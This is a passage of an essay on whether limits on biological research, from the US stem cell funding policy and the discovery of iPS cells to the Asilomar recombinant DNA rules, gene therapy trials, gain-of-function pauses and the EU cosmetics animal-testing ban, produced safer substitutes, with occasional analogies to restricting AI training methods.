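By the end of 2009, scientists had created more than 1,000 human embryonic stem cell lines, but most research still relied on a handful made before the cut-off date. Several researchers blamed the policy, arguing that federal grants had tied American laboratories to the old lines and that the laboratories kept using them out of habit after the limit ended.

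Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues (2013), in *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, proposed instead that the earliest lines come to dominate because scientists prefer materials that they already have or that others have tested. They found that 996 of 2,338 studies used the same line, Thomson's H9. They then simulated a field in which each study uses two lines. Each choice has a 15% chance of being a new line, and otherwise the scientists pick an old one in proportion to how often others have used it. The simulation included no government policy, but it produced a pattern very like the real one.

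Two further findings support their view. Scientists' choice of lines did not correlate with how strict their country's rules were. When California's stem cell agency offered money for research on any line, 77% of the studies it helped to fund used only lines that had been eligible for federal funding under Bush. Even among studies without any NIH money, the figure was 67%.

This evidence does not rule out that the policy had an effect. If a line's early popularity leads more scientists to use it, a temporary push can have lasting effects, as in the theory of directed technical change. Federal approval might have given the old lines some of their early advantage, and Californian scientists might have kept using them because they had trained on them. But approval alone can't explain why H9 appeared in 996 studies and another approved line in only 8. Schuldt and colleagues accept that other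 models might fit the data and that policy may have had some influence.

### Countries with stricter laws

Countries that restricted the research itself, often by making it illegal, fell much further behind in it than the US did. The countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as strict, including Germany, Italy, France and Japan, published 11% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers. Germany's shares were 4% and 8%.

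The result does not depend on how the researchers classified particular countries. Moon and Cho count Japan as permissive, but without Japan the strict group's shares would be 7% and 19%, almost the same ratio. *Countries’ Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores* also reports that countries with more permissive rules concentrated more on these cells, and that Italy and Germany, with the strictest rules, scored very low.

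Laws may not be the only cause, because countries where many people object to embryo research are more likely to restrict it, and their scientists are more likely to avoid it anyway. Still, these countries remained strong in other stem cell research, so a general weakness in biology can't explain the gap.

It is harder to tell whether the missing research moved elsewhere. If the strict countries had done about two thirds less embryonic stem cell work than their other stem cell research would suggest, and no other country had done more, the strict countries' share would have fallen from 28% to 11%. The permissive countries' share would have risen from 43% to about 53%, and the American share from 29% to about 36%. The actual permissive and American shares were 54% and 34%, so the figures are consistent with a loss of research and little or no relocation.

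There is some other evidence that foreign scientists responded to restrictions. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews with people in the field in China, India and Brazil who saw American reluctance as an opportunity to catch up.

The contrast between the US and the strict countries suggests that the legal form of a limit matters a great deal. American scientists could legally replace federal money with other money, but other funding did not help a German scientist whose experiment was illegal at home. A law against a method of training AI would similarly be harder to avoid than a condition on grants, unless the developer moved the work abroad.

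### Whether scientists changed their methods

Neither of the two main studies measures whether scientists moved to safer or more ethically acceptable methods. Furman and colleagues say their approach is very poor at detecting moves into entirely new fields. A scientist who gave up embryonic cells for adult ones but still cited Thomson's paper would count as continuing the restricted research. Vakili and colleagues compare whole fields and do not follow individual scientists between them.

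Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cell work with other stem cell work, and they warn that scientists could easily switch between the two. If many Americans had switched, American output on other stem cells would have risen, and embryonic work would have looked especially weak beside it. Instead, the gap was smaller than in the other comparisons. This is a reason to doubt that the policy caused a large shift, but it can't rule out a modest one. Americans published roughly 630 papers on human embryonic stem cells and about 18,600 on other stem cells between 1999 and 2010. Even if the policy had diverted another 630 papers from embryonic to other stem cells, output on other stem cells would have grown by only about 3%.

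Publication counts also don't measure safety. Most of the lines created before August 2001 had been grown on mouse cells and contaminated by them, which made them less suitable for treating patients. The policy therefore steered federally funded scientists towards cells that were more acceptable by its own moral standard but, at least at first, medically worse. Better ways of growing the cells later reduced this problem, and the first embryonic cells that doctors transplanted into a patient came from one of Thomson's original lines.

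The studies also do not show whether the policy encouraged anyone to look for ways to get similar cells without embryos, such as reprogramming adult cells.

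## A case history: did limits on embryo research lead to reprogrammed stem cells?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University reported what is now the best-known way of getting such cells without embryos. They had turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. They called the results induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, pluripotent meaning able to become any cell type in the body. A year later two teams did the same with human cells. Some defenders of President Bush's funding limit credit it with the discovery. If they are right, this is a clear example of an ethical limit leading scientists to a more acceptable method.

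### How Yamanaka and Takahashi found the four genes

A skin cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes but use different ones. Proteins called transcription factors control which genes are active. Yamanaka guessed that certain factors keep embryonic stem cells flexible, and that a skin cell forced to make the same factors might become flexible too. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, Yamanaka (2012) recalls that he did not know whether he would need one factor or a hundred, and thought the project might take 30 years or longer.

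His team searched a database of mouse gene activity for genes that embryonic stem cells use and other tissues do not. By 2004 they had 24 candidates. They also had a quick test from an earlier experiment, in which they had bred mice with a drug-resistance gene in place of Fbox15, a gene active only in embryonic stem cells and early embryos. They had expected the loss of Fbox15 to be fatal and were disappointed when the mice were healthy. Ordinary cells from these mice died when exposed to the drug, so any cell that survived had probably become like an embryonic stem cell.

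Takahashi used viruses to insert the 24 genes into these cells one at a time, and none of the cells survived the drug. He then inserted all 24 at once, as practice for a larger search, and several colonies grew. Yamanaka suspected contamination and had him repeat the experiment again and again. Takahashi next left out one gene at a time, which took far fewer experiments than the 10,626 needed to test every possible set of four. Without Oct3/4 or Klf4 he got no colonies, without Sox2 only a few, and without c-Myc the colonies had the wrong shape. These four genes were enough by themselves.

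In 2007 Yamanaka's team repeated the result in human skin cells with the same four genes. James Thomson's group, which had isolated the first human embryonic stem cells, reported making human iPS cells at the same time. Thomson's group also used Oct3/4 and Sox2, but used Nanog and Lin28 instead of the other two genes. It therefore did more than copy Yamanaka's method, although it had had more than a year to learn from the mouse result.

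### Why Yamanaka chose the project

Accounts that give Yamanaka a moral motive usually begin with his visit to a friend's fertility clinic, where he looked at an embryo under a microscope. In a 2007 interview quoted in the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Public Comment* (2026), he remembered realising that "there was such a small difference between it and my daughters" and deciding that there must be another way. The institute opposes abortion and offers the story as evidence that ethical concern produced iPS cells. But Yamanaka also said he was not against using embryonic cells "to save patients", according to *Turning Back the Cellular Clock*, a 2008 Scientific American profile.

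Yamanaka has cited a more ordinary motive at least as consistently. After Thomson's discovery, many laboratories tried to turn embryonic stem cells into heart cells, nerve cells and other types. Yamanaka had a small new laboratory and did not think it could compete, so he decided to work in the opposite direction. He gave this explanation to Scientific American, repeated it in 2010 in the Los Angeles Times' *Reverting cells to their embryonic state, without the embryos*, and included it in his Nobel lecture. This motive fits badly with the idea that limits drove him to the alternative, because he was avoiding competition from the many people who were free to do the obvious research. Stricter limits everywhere would have reduced that competition and given him less reason to avoid the field.

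Scientists also had a medical reason to reprogram cells. A patient's immune system may reject cells that come from someone else's embryo, but it should tolerate cells made from the patient's own skin. A scientist with no moral objection to embryo research would still have wanted such cells.

Even if Yamanaka's visit to the clinic was decisive, it is evidence that his conscience shaped his research, not that the law did. He could have reacted the same way in a country with no restrictions on embryo research.

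### Japan's rules and the American funding limit

Japan's rules are more likely than America's to have influenced Yamanaka. He says that when Thomson published in 1998, scientists in Japan were not allowed to use human embryonic stem cells, and he calls the field "a distant and forbidden world". Ten years later the work was legal, but researchers could spend up to a year on paperwork before getting access. Yamanaka told Scientific American that the country's only human embryonic stem cells were about ten metres below his office, in a room he had never had permission to enter.

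So the law did close one path to him, but it is less clear that he would otherwise have taken it. He was already working on mouse embryonic stem cells, which the rules did not cover, and he found his four genes entirely in mice. He has said he wanted to stay out of the race to turn embryonic cells into other tissues, which was the main thing he could have done with human cells. The rules probably made his choice easier and may have helped persuade him that medicine needed another source of cells, but he does not say that they made him start.

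The American limit came too late to have started the project. Yamanaka set up his laboratory in December 1999 and has said his interest in the problem began in 2000. Bush announced his policy in August 2001. Bush put more emphasis on funding alternatives to embryo research in his second term, which began in 2005, but by then Yamanaka already had all 24 candidate genes.

The policy might instead have influenced Thomson's group, but it did not force him to give up his original cell lines, because they qualified for federal money.

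The limit more plausibly affected what happened after the discovery. American laboratories could use federal grants for iPS cells without having to check when an embryo had been destroyed. This was a real advantage from late 2007 until President Obama relaxed the policy in March 2009, and Scientific American reported that many researchers were switching. It is unknown how many would have switched anyway, because iPS cells were also easier to obtain and could carry the genes of a patient with the disease under study. Those advantages outlasted the policy.

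### What the substitute owed to the restricted field

Yamanaka names three lines of earlier research behind his discovery, and the first two did not need human embryos. The first began in 1962, when John Gurdon moved the nucleus of a tadpole's intestinal cell into a frog egg and grew an adult frog from it. This proved that a specialised cell keeps the instructions for the whole body. Ian Wilmut's team showed the same for mammals by cloning Dolly the sheep, and in 2001 Takashi Tada fused mouse embryonic stem cells with ordinary cells and found that the embryonic cells could reprogram the ordinary ones. The second line showed that a single factor, MyoD, could turn connective tissue cells into muscle cells, which suggested that a few factors might be enough to change a cell's identity.

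The third was research on embryonic stem cells. Martin Evans and Gail Martin isolated them from mice in 1981, and later work identified Oct3/4 and Sox2 as essential to their ability to become other cell types. Most of this work also used mice, so the 2006 discovery technically relied little on the restricted field.

Scientists relied heavily on research with human embryonic stem cells to make human iPS cells. It took 17 years to get from mouse to human embryonic stem cells, because the two look different and need different conditions to grow. Yamanaka needed only one year to get from mouse to human iPS cells, because he already knew from Thomson's work how to grow human stem cells of this type and what they should look like. Yamanaka says that without the earlier reports on human embryonic stem cells, "we could have never generated human iPS cells". Thomson's group relied on the restricted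 cells even more directly, since it first tested its candidate genes on cells it had grown from human embryonic stem cells.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) puts this more strongly: "Without hES cell research, there would be no iPS cells." That claim is too strong for mouse iPS cells. But hES cell research, the restricted field, also helped keep Yamanaka in science. He was discouraged after returning to Japan from the US and was close to going back to surgery. He names Thomson's 1998 paper and getting his own laboratory as the two events that changed his mind.

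If every country had banned human embryonic stem cell research before 1998, human iPS cells would probably have arrived later. The American policy caused much less delay because it let scientists keep studying existing lines. Researchers had to compare human iPS cells with embryonic ones. If AI researchers likewise have to test safer designs against current models, a limit that blocked access to those models might delay the designs it was meant to encourage.

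### The argument over whether the limits were vindicated

An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics, defends Bush's policy, arguing that refusing to fund newly created embryonic lines "propelled the development of alternatives" and that iPS cells came into being, or at least got a big boost, as a direct result. As evidence that scientists now prefer iPS cells, the essay notes that in about 2018 NIH was set to spend 50% more on human iPS cells than on human embryonic stem cells.

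The dates already rule out the stronger half of this claim, and the spending figures also support it less than they appear to. NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008 and was set to spend $266 million ten years later, about three times as much, even as research on reprogrammed cells was growing. The New Atlantis reasonably treats this growth as disappointing compared with what Democrats had promised, but the new field seems to have grown alongside the old one rather than replaced it.

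Loike and Fischbach, two bioethicists at Columbia University, make a more careful version of this argument in *Benefits of the stem cell ban*. They believe the restriction and the public debate around it sped up work on alternatives, but accept that it is hard to establish whether the discoveries would have come as quickly without the restriction. They also wanted more federal money for embryonic stem cell research, so they were not defending the policy as a whole.

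Others argue that the limits only delayed research. They often quote Thomson, who was asked whether he had expected so much controversy and said, "Had this become normal science eight years ago, we'd be past it already." Because he was talking about the controversy, the remark is weak evidence about lost discoveries. A defender of Bush replied in First Things' *James Thomson and the Bush ESCR Funding Policy* that the policy was meant to keep embryo research from becoming normal. If it had become normal, the defender argued, nobody would have worried about embryos any more, and the iPS breakthrough might never have happened.

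This reply works for scientists whose motive was to avoid the controversy, but less well for Yamanaka, who also had to consider competition and immune rejection.

Other evidence supports the claim that the limits slowed research better than Thomson's remark does. In the early 2000s, American scientists produced much less research on embryonic stem cells than expected, and Yamanaka told the Los Angeles Times that the first clinical trial of embryonic cells took so long partly because of the ethical controversy. Since methods for turning embryonic cells into other tissues also work on iPS cells, any delay in embryonic research probably delayed iPS treatments too. The discovery of iPS cells was less vulnerable to such delays, because the methods Yamanaka needed for growing human cells dated from 1998.

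Both sides have to allow for luck. The New Atlantis concedes that Bush's position "was accommodated by luck" and that such luck will not always occur. Yamanaka did not expect to find the answer among his first 24 genes and had already started preparing a larger search. In a profile on the Nobel Prize's *Shinya Yamanaka* page, he says that many people had thought of reprogramming skin cells but considered it too slow and risky to try. He told Takahashi that the project would most likely fail, and that Yamanaka would then open a small clinic and hire him as a receptionist. If one of the four genes had been missing from the list, the search might well have lasted the decades Yamanaka had planned for, and defenders of the limit would have had much less evidence for their case.

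### The first iPS cells were more dangerous

iPS cells were morally better from the start, but at first they were medically worse. All pluripotent cells carry some risk of tumours, because any that are still unspecialised when transplanted can keep multiplying. Yamanaka's method added two further risks.

One was c-Myc, a powerful cancer gene. "Making iPS cells is very similar to making cancer," Yamanaka told Scientific American. In an experiment by his laboratory, six of 37 mice given iPS cells made with c-Myc died of tumours, while none of 26 given cells made without it had died after 100 days. (These figures come from the magazine's 2012 correction; the original article had 100 mice in each group.) The groups are small, but if c-Myc made no difference, all six deaths would fall in the first group only about 3% of the time.

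The other risk came from the retroviruses that carried the genes into the cell. A retrovirus inserts genes into the cell's own DNA, and an insertion in the wrong place can cause a mutation that leads to cancer.

Researchers dealt with both problems fairly quickly. In 2008 a Harvard team made mouse iPS cells with an adenovirus, a safer carrier, and Yamanaka's laboratory made them with plasmids, small rings of DNA. By 2012 his group could make human iPS cells without inserting anything permanently into their DNA, and had found other genes that could replace c-Myc. The researchers had a strong reason to hurry, since no regulator would have approved a treatment that gave patients cancer. An AI developer who switched to a more acceptable method might not have to pass a similar safety review before selling the result.

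So far the clinical record is reassuring. In *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived therapies in clinical trial* (2025), Kirkeby, Main and Carpenter counted more than 1,200 patients who had received products made from either kind of cell, and found no general safety problem. *Clinical trials using human pluripotent stem cells worldwide* (2025), a summary from reNEW, the stem cell centre where Kirkeby works, states that no controlled trial had reported a tumour.

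One of the original advantages has shrunk. By 2012 Yamanaka thought that making separate cells for every patient would be too slow and expensive for routine use. A patient with a spinal injury does best with a transplant within a month, but the cells take several months to prepare. He planned instead to stock cells from 140 donors with common tissue types, enough to match up to 90% of Japan's population.

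### How far iPS cells have replaced embryonic ones

Nearly two decades after the discovery, doctors are testing both embryonic and iPS cells. Kirkeby and colleagues identified 116 approved trials of 83 products by December 2024. The Charlotte Lozier Institute reads their review as showing that trials of embryonic cells have been tapering off since 2019 while trials of iPS cells have grown. The institute wants to end federal funding for embryonic cells, but a second review, *The Future of Regenerative Medicine*, also dates the switch to about 2018. *Pluripotent Stem Cells in Clinical Setting* (Ilic and Ogilvie, 2022) lists 90 trials registered by the end of 2021. Counting the older trials, more used embryonic cells than iPS cells, although the iPS trials had nearly twice as many participants.

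The most advanced products come from both sources:

| Therapy | Condition | Made from | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReHeart | Heart failure caused by narrowed arteries | iPS cells | Conditional approval in Japan, March 2026 |
| Amchepry | Parkinson's disease | iPS cells | Conditional approval in Japan, March 2026 |
| Bemdaneprocel | Parkinson's disease | Embryonic stem cells | Phase 3 trial |
| Zimislecel | Type 1 diabetes | Embryonic stem cells | Phase 3 trial |

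The Japanese approvals were the first anywhere for products made from iPS cells, as Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World’s 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* (2026) reported. They do not prove that iPS cells are a better source of treatments than embryonic stem cells. Japan gives regenerative products conditional, time-limited approval before companies have shown conclusively that they work. Hiroshi Kawaguchi, a surgeon quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use*, called the evidence very limited because the studies involved only seven or eight patients and had no randomised control groups. An embryonic product that has to complete a large trial first will reach the market later, even if it is just as good.

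Zimislecel has the more striking results. Of 12 patients who received a full dose, ten no longer needed insulin a year later, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar after the first three months. They have to take drugs that suppress the immune system, and one participant died of an infection that the investigator linked to those drugs. Published results describe the therapy only as "stem cell-derived", so it is easy to mistake it for a success of iPS cells. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno states in The Hastings Center's *Sweet Vindication for Stem Cell Research, and American Science* that the cells came from human embryonic stem cells. He thinks the therapy's success vindicates the people who kept the restricted research going. He also gives Bush's compromise some credit, because it allowed enough federal funding for the work to continue.

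In January 2026 the US National Institutes of Health stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for federal funding and invited comments on which research could switch to alternatives and which could not (NIH, 2026). It noted that its spending on embryonic cells had levelled off since 2019 while its spending on iPS cells kept rising, and that it had approved no new line since December 2023. Scientists may still use the 503 lines already on its list. The notice came a day after NIH ended its support for research on fetal tissue from elective abortions.

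ISSCR replied in April that iPS cells "do not replace" embryonic ones, because scientists use embryonic cells as the standard for checking iPS cells. The University of California Office of the President made the same point in *UC Response to NIH Pause on New Submissions to the NIH Human* (2026), adding that iPS cells vary more in quality. Stem cell researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued in *Share your feedback with the NIH* that embryonic cells are the only human model for some work on fertility and the first days of development. All three represent scientists who use embryonic cells and have an interest in keeping them available, but their argument is specific and explains why the two fields have grown together. The two kinds of cell are substitutes as raw material for a treatment but partly complements in the laboratory, where progress on one creates work for the other.

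The University of California opposed any reduction for now, but described how a good one would work. NIH would fund better alternatives, set scientific benchmarks for when an alternative is equivalent, and phase in the change so that current projects could finish. This is nearly the reverse of the conditional limit Pachocki proposed for AI, because the restriction would begin, rather than end, when researchers reached the milestone.

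### What one case can prove

The history of iPS cells shows that an acceptable substitute can be found much sooner than specialists expect. Yamanaka expected the search to take decades, and most of his competitors thought it wasn't worth starting, but his small laboratory finished it in about six years. AI developers who insist that there is no practical alternative to a method someone wants to restrict may also be sincere but wrong.

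The case is only modest evidence that limits produce substitutes. Countries with strict rules on embryo research, including Japan, published 28% of the world's papers on stem cells other than embryonic ones between 1999 and 2010. If the rules had no influence, the chance that the discovery would come from one of those countries was therefore roughly 28%. Even if a theory implied that the discovery was certain to come from a strict country, the fact that it did would multiply the theory's odds by only about 3.6. Someone who had given that theory a one in five chance would now give it a little under one in two, and Yamanaka's own account of his motives should then lower that figure.

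The case is also famous because it ended well, with a Nobel Prize. Limits that produced no substitute get less attention, so anyone who collects examples from memory will overestimate how often limits lead to substitutes.

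## Case histories of other limits on biological research

Besides embryo research, scientists, regulators and governments have since the 1970s limited gene splicing, gene therapy, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and tests on animals. The first three limits were responses to physical danger, so they are better evidence than the stem cell policy on whether limits make research safer.

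### Recombinant DNA and the race to make insulin

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it or make a protein from it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course that Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the experiment, and Berg suspended this line of work.

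*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how their restraint created an opening for others. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used techniques from Berg's department but replaced the tumour virus with bacterial plasmids. In 1973 they got bacteria to copy spliced genes, and Stanford later patented the method in their names. The more cautious laboratory had lost its lead, as sceptics of voluntary limits would expect. Cohen and Boyer avoided the hazard that had worried Pollack, but their plasmids carried antibiotic resistance, which worried other biologists.

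In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. This moratorium was not binding, because nobody could enforce it, but Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. NIH adopted their conclusions as interim rules, and in June 1976 it issued detailed guidelines that bound scientists with NIH grants but not private companies.

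The guidelines relied on physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, which was close to normal laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that could not survive if they escaped. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, had argued for this at Asilomar. Roy Curtiss and colleagues then developed χ1776, a strain of *E. coli* that cannot grow without certain nutrients, including diaminopimelic acid. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* identifies it as the first such strain built for safety.

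χ1776 was a safer substitute that researchers developed because of a limit, but it didn't last. Hoffmann, Diggans and colleagues (2023), in *Safety by design*, explain that it could not colonise the gut, but that researchers later dropped it for strains that were easier to work with. Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with the standard laboratory strain as harmless and called for looser rules. Researchers had little reason to put up with an awkward strain once they no longer believed in the danger.

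#### Three routes to human insulin

People with diabetes then injected insulin from cows and pigs, so a bacterium that made human insulin would be valuable. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes three teams that tried to produce one. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a group at UCSF wanted to copy the natural gene. They could practise on rat genes in moderately secure laboratories, but the guidelines required P4 laboratories for human genes, and very few existed. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build the gene from commercially available chemicals. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could do its splicing in a rented warehouse.

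Genentech's team made human insulin in bacteria on 24 August 1978, about 26 months after NIH issued the guidelines. Gilbert's group had a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England, but its genetic material was contaminated during preparations for the trip, and a month was too short to start again. Axel Ullrich of UCSF took his material to a laboratory in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, but it was contaminated on the way. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978) reported that Harvard's own high-containment laboratory began work on 31 October, after Genentech had already succeeded.

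These moves show that relocation need not mean weaker oversight. Ullrich went to France because the containment rules there were slightly looser, but Gilbert went to England to find a laboratory secure enough to meet the American rules. Both trips were temporary, but Ullrich and a colleague made a more lasting move to private industry when they left UCSF for Genentech.

The rules clearly influenced Genentech's choice of method. Yi writes that Boyer wanted to avoid both P4 laboratories and the regulatory breaches he had seen derail other projects. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". But both methods were already known, so the rules probably tipped the choice between them. Riggs and his colleague Keiichi Itakura had worked with Boyer on a short piece of synthetic DNA before Genentech hired them, and had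 asked NIH for money to synthesise the gene for another hormone. Synthesis also suited a company because it could yield a product without showing how the natural gene worked, which the university scientists wanted to know.

Stern also notes that methods for reading and synthesising genes advanced considerably while recombinant experiments were on hold. The timing makes it doubtful that the moratorium redirected effort towards synthesis. The best-known result, an artificial gene that Har Gobind Khorana's group at MIT announced in 1976, had taken nine years, so most of the work came before the moratorium. Itakura then cut the time needed to synthesise a gene from years to weeks.

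Even scientists with NIH grants did not always follow the NIH rules. In early 1977 the UCSF group used a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the resulting bacteria for about a month before abandoning them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

#### Whether the rules made anyone safer

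Genentech's method was safer by the standard of the guidelines, which were strict about natural DNA because an unknown fragment might contain a hidden tumour virus. A synthetic gene contains only the sequence a chemist has chosen. But the danger seems to have been negligible. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. If that is right, neither synthetic genes nor strict laboratory precautions can have prevented much harm.

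Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, warns against using this hindsight to judge the people at Asilomar, who had little evidence and needed some of the forbidden experiments to get more. They may well have been right to be careful, but their rules probably reduced harm very little. The restrictions also set research back only modestly. The moratorium lasted about seven months, although some work had to wait for the 1976 guidelines, and NIH did not substantially relax those until the end of 1978.

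### Gene therapy after the leukaemia cases

Early gene therapy trials harmed some patients. SCID-X1 is a rare inherited disease in which a fault in one gene leaves boys without a working immune system from birth. In 1999 doctors in Paris began treating it by removing blood-forming cells from patients' bone marrow, using a modified mouse virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returning the cells. Doctors in London soon did the same. Most of the 20 patients in the two trials developed lasting immunity. But *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches in Patients With X-Linked Severe Combined* reports that six of them got leukaemia between 2 and 14 years after treatment. Five responded to chemotherapy, and one died.

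Like the viruses used to make the first iPS cells, this one was a retrovirus, and the doctors could not control where it inserted itself. It also carried an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that strongly activates nearby genes. When the virus inserted itself next to a gene that can cause cancer, usually LMO2, the enhancer switched that gene on.

French authorities stopped the Paris trial in 2002. In January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration suspended 27 trials that used similar viruses in blood-forming cells, though it soon let some resume for patients who had no good alternative. Researchers responded by changing the vector, the virus that carries the gene. They turned to self-inactivating vectors, which lack the virus's own enhancer and so are less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. Virologists had built such vectors in the 1980s, but the idea became attractive after people saw the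 harm in the leukaemia cases. Makers of CT scanners likewise revived an old low-dose method after the publicised overdoses.

Doctors began treating SCID-X1 patients with a redesigned, self-inactivating vector around 2010, about eight years after the Paris trial stopped. Moving the trials abroad would not have helped much, because the old vector would have been just as dangerous there, and no company could hope to sell a treatment that caused leukaemia in almost a third of patients.

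#### How safe the new vectors are

In 2014 researchers reported on nine boys who had received a self-inactivating version of the mouse virus. One had died of an infection, and none had leukaemia after one to three years. In 2019 another team reported on eight infants treated with a vector based on a lentivirus, a different kind of retrovirus. None had leukaemia after a median of 16 months. The absence of leukaemia is limited evidence of safety, because the cases in the first trials took at least two years to appear. In 2016 *Advances of gene therapy for primary immunodeficiencies* counted five leukaemias in those trials, and doctors later found a sixth. There is stronger evidence from the nine boys' cells. Compared with patients in the first trials, the boys had fewer cells in which the virus had inserted itself near LMO2 and other cancer genes.

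Results from another immune disease, ADA deficiency, are less informative. In 2021 doctors reported that none of 50 patients treated with a lentiviral vector had developed leukaemia. But patients with this disease had rarely developed leukaemia with the old vectors either, even though the virus had inserted itself near the same genes.

The new vectors are not always safe. In 2024, doctors reported blood cancers in seven of 67 boys they had treated for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a fatal brain disease. The vector was self-inactivating, but its designers had put a different strong viral switch inside it to activate the therapeutic gene, so it still carried the general hazard of inserting a powerful switch at random. *Mouse Transplant Models for Evaluating the Oncogenic Risk of a Self-Inactivating XSCID* reports that researchers have struggled to find laboratory tests that predict whether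 a vector will cause cancer in patients. An AI regulator who approved a design because it lacked a known fault could make a similar mistake.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial experiments make a virus deadlier or help it spread between mammals, so that scientists can learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. The new virus might escape, or someone might misuse the method. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

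The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. The other 11 may have waited as long as three years. Eleven projects are too few to show much, even with methods as careful as those Furman and colleagues used to study stem cell research. A count of stopped projects also leaves out the controversial proposals that some scientists avoid making once they expect trouble.

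Safer substitutes existed for some, but not all, of the work. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani proposed alternatives such as studying single viral proteins or using viruses that cannot reproduce. These methods can show whether a mutation helps a virus enter a cell. Supporters of the riskier experiments reply that only tests with a whole virus in a living animal can show whether the virus will spread.

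There is even less evidence on whether limits cause scientists to move their work abroad. Critics often point to research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, part of which NIH funded through an American nonprofit. But the grant began before the pause, and in 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover the experiments. The case involves a dispute over how to define the restricted research, not scientists moving abroad to escape a limit.

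#### The 2026 funding ban

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new policy on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and suspended federal funding for such research in the meantime. The policy was due that September, but the White House missed the deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the policy, as saying there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027, and set up the reviews the policy requires. By then the pause will have lasted about 20 months instead of the planned four or so.

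The policy prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results and could seriously harm society. The results include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. If research only might produce such a result, an independent body must review it before it gets federal money. The policy also bars federal funding for any life sciences research in countries the government lists as a concern.

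Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens. Scientists could avoid such a rule by working on an unlisted virus, much as paper makers avoided the rules on BPA by switching to bisphenol S. A rule based on results closes this loophole, but it requires scientists to predict the results of an experiment before doing it. A university that gets this wrong can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so cautious universities may avoid harmless research as well.

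The policy leaves two other routes open. It does not ban privately funded experiments, though universities that receive federal life sciences money must report them each year. Stopping these experiments would require a new law, according to the policy. The policy also generally allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, while a group of officials monitors how AI is changing the field. This research could be a safer substitute because computer models cannot infect anyone. But it could also produce a dangerous design that someone else then makes, in which case the ban would have replaced a risk of accident with a risk of misuse.

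### Animal testing and fetal tissue

A 1993 European Union law was to ban the sale of cosmetics tested on animals from 1998, but allowed a delay if scientists had not developed alternatives. They had not, and the EU postponed the ban. In 2003 it set firm dates. Companies had to stop testing finished products on animals in 2004 and ingredients in 2009. From March 2013, nobody could sell a cosmetic in the EU if its makers had, after the relevant dates, tested it on animals to meet the EU's cosmetics rules. This last stage took effect even though scientists still had no full replacement for some animal tests, including those for harm to fertility.

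Researchers developed substitutes for animal tests where the biology was simplest. Companies can now test whether a chemical burns or irritates skin by putting it on a thin layer of human skin grown in a laboratory. International regulators accepted such tests for burns in 2004 and for irritation in 2010. In 2021 they accepted combinations of laboratory tests and computer predictions that predict allergic skin reactions in humans about as well as the older mouse test does. Effects that depend on the whole body, such as damage to a developing fetus, are much harder to reproduce in a dish.

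The ban was only partly responsible for these tests. The French cosmetics company L'Oréal had been growing human skin since about 1980, but the ban gave companies a deadline and regulators a reason to approve the new methods. The EU also backed the ban with funding. From 2011, it and the industry each contributed about €25 million to a programme on long-term toxicity, which produced useful methods but no complete replacement for animal tests.

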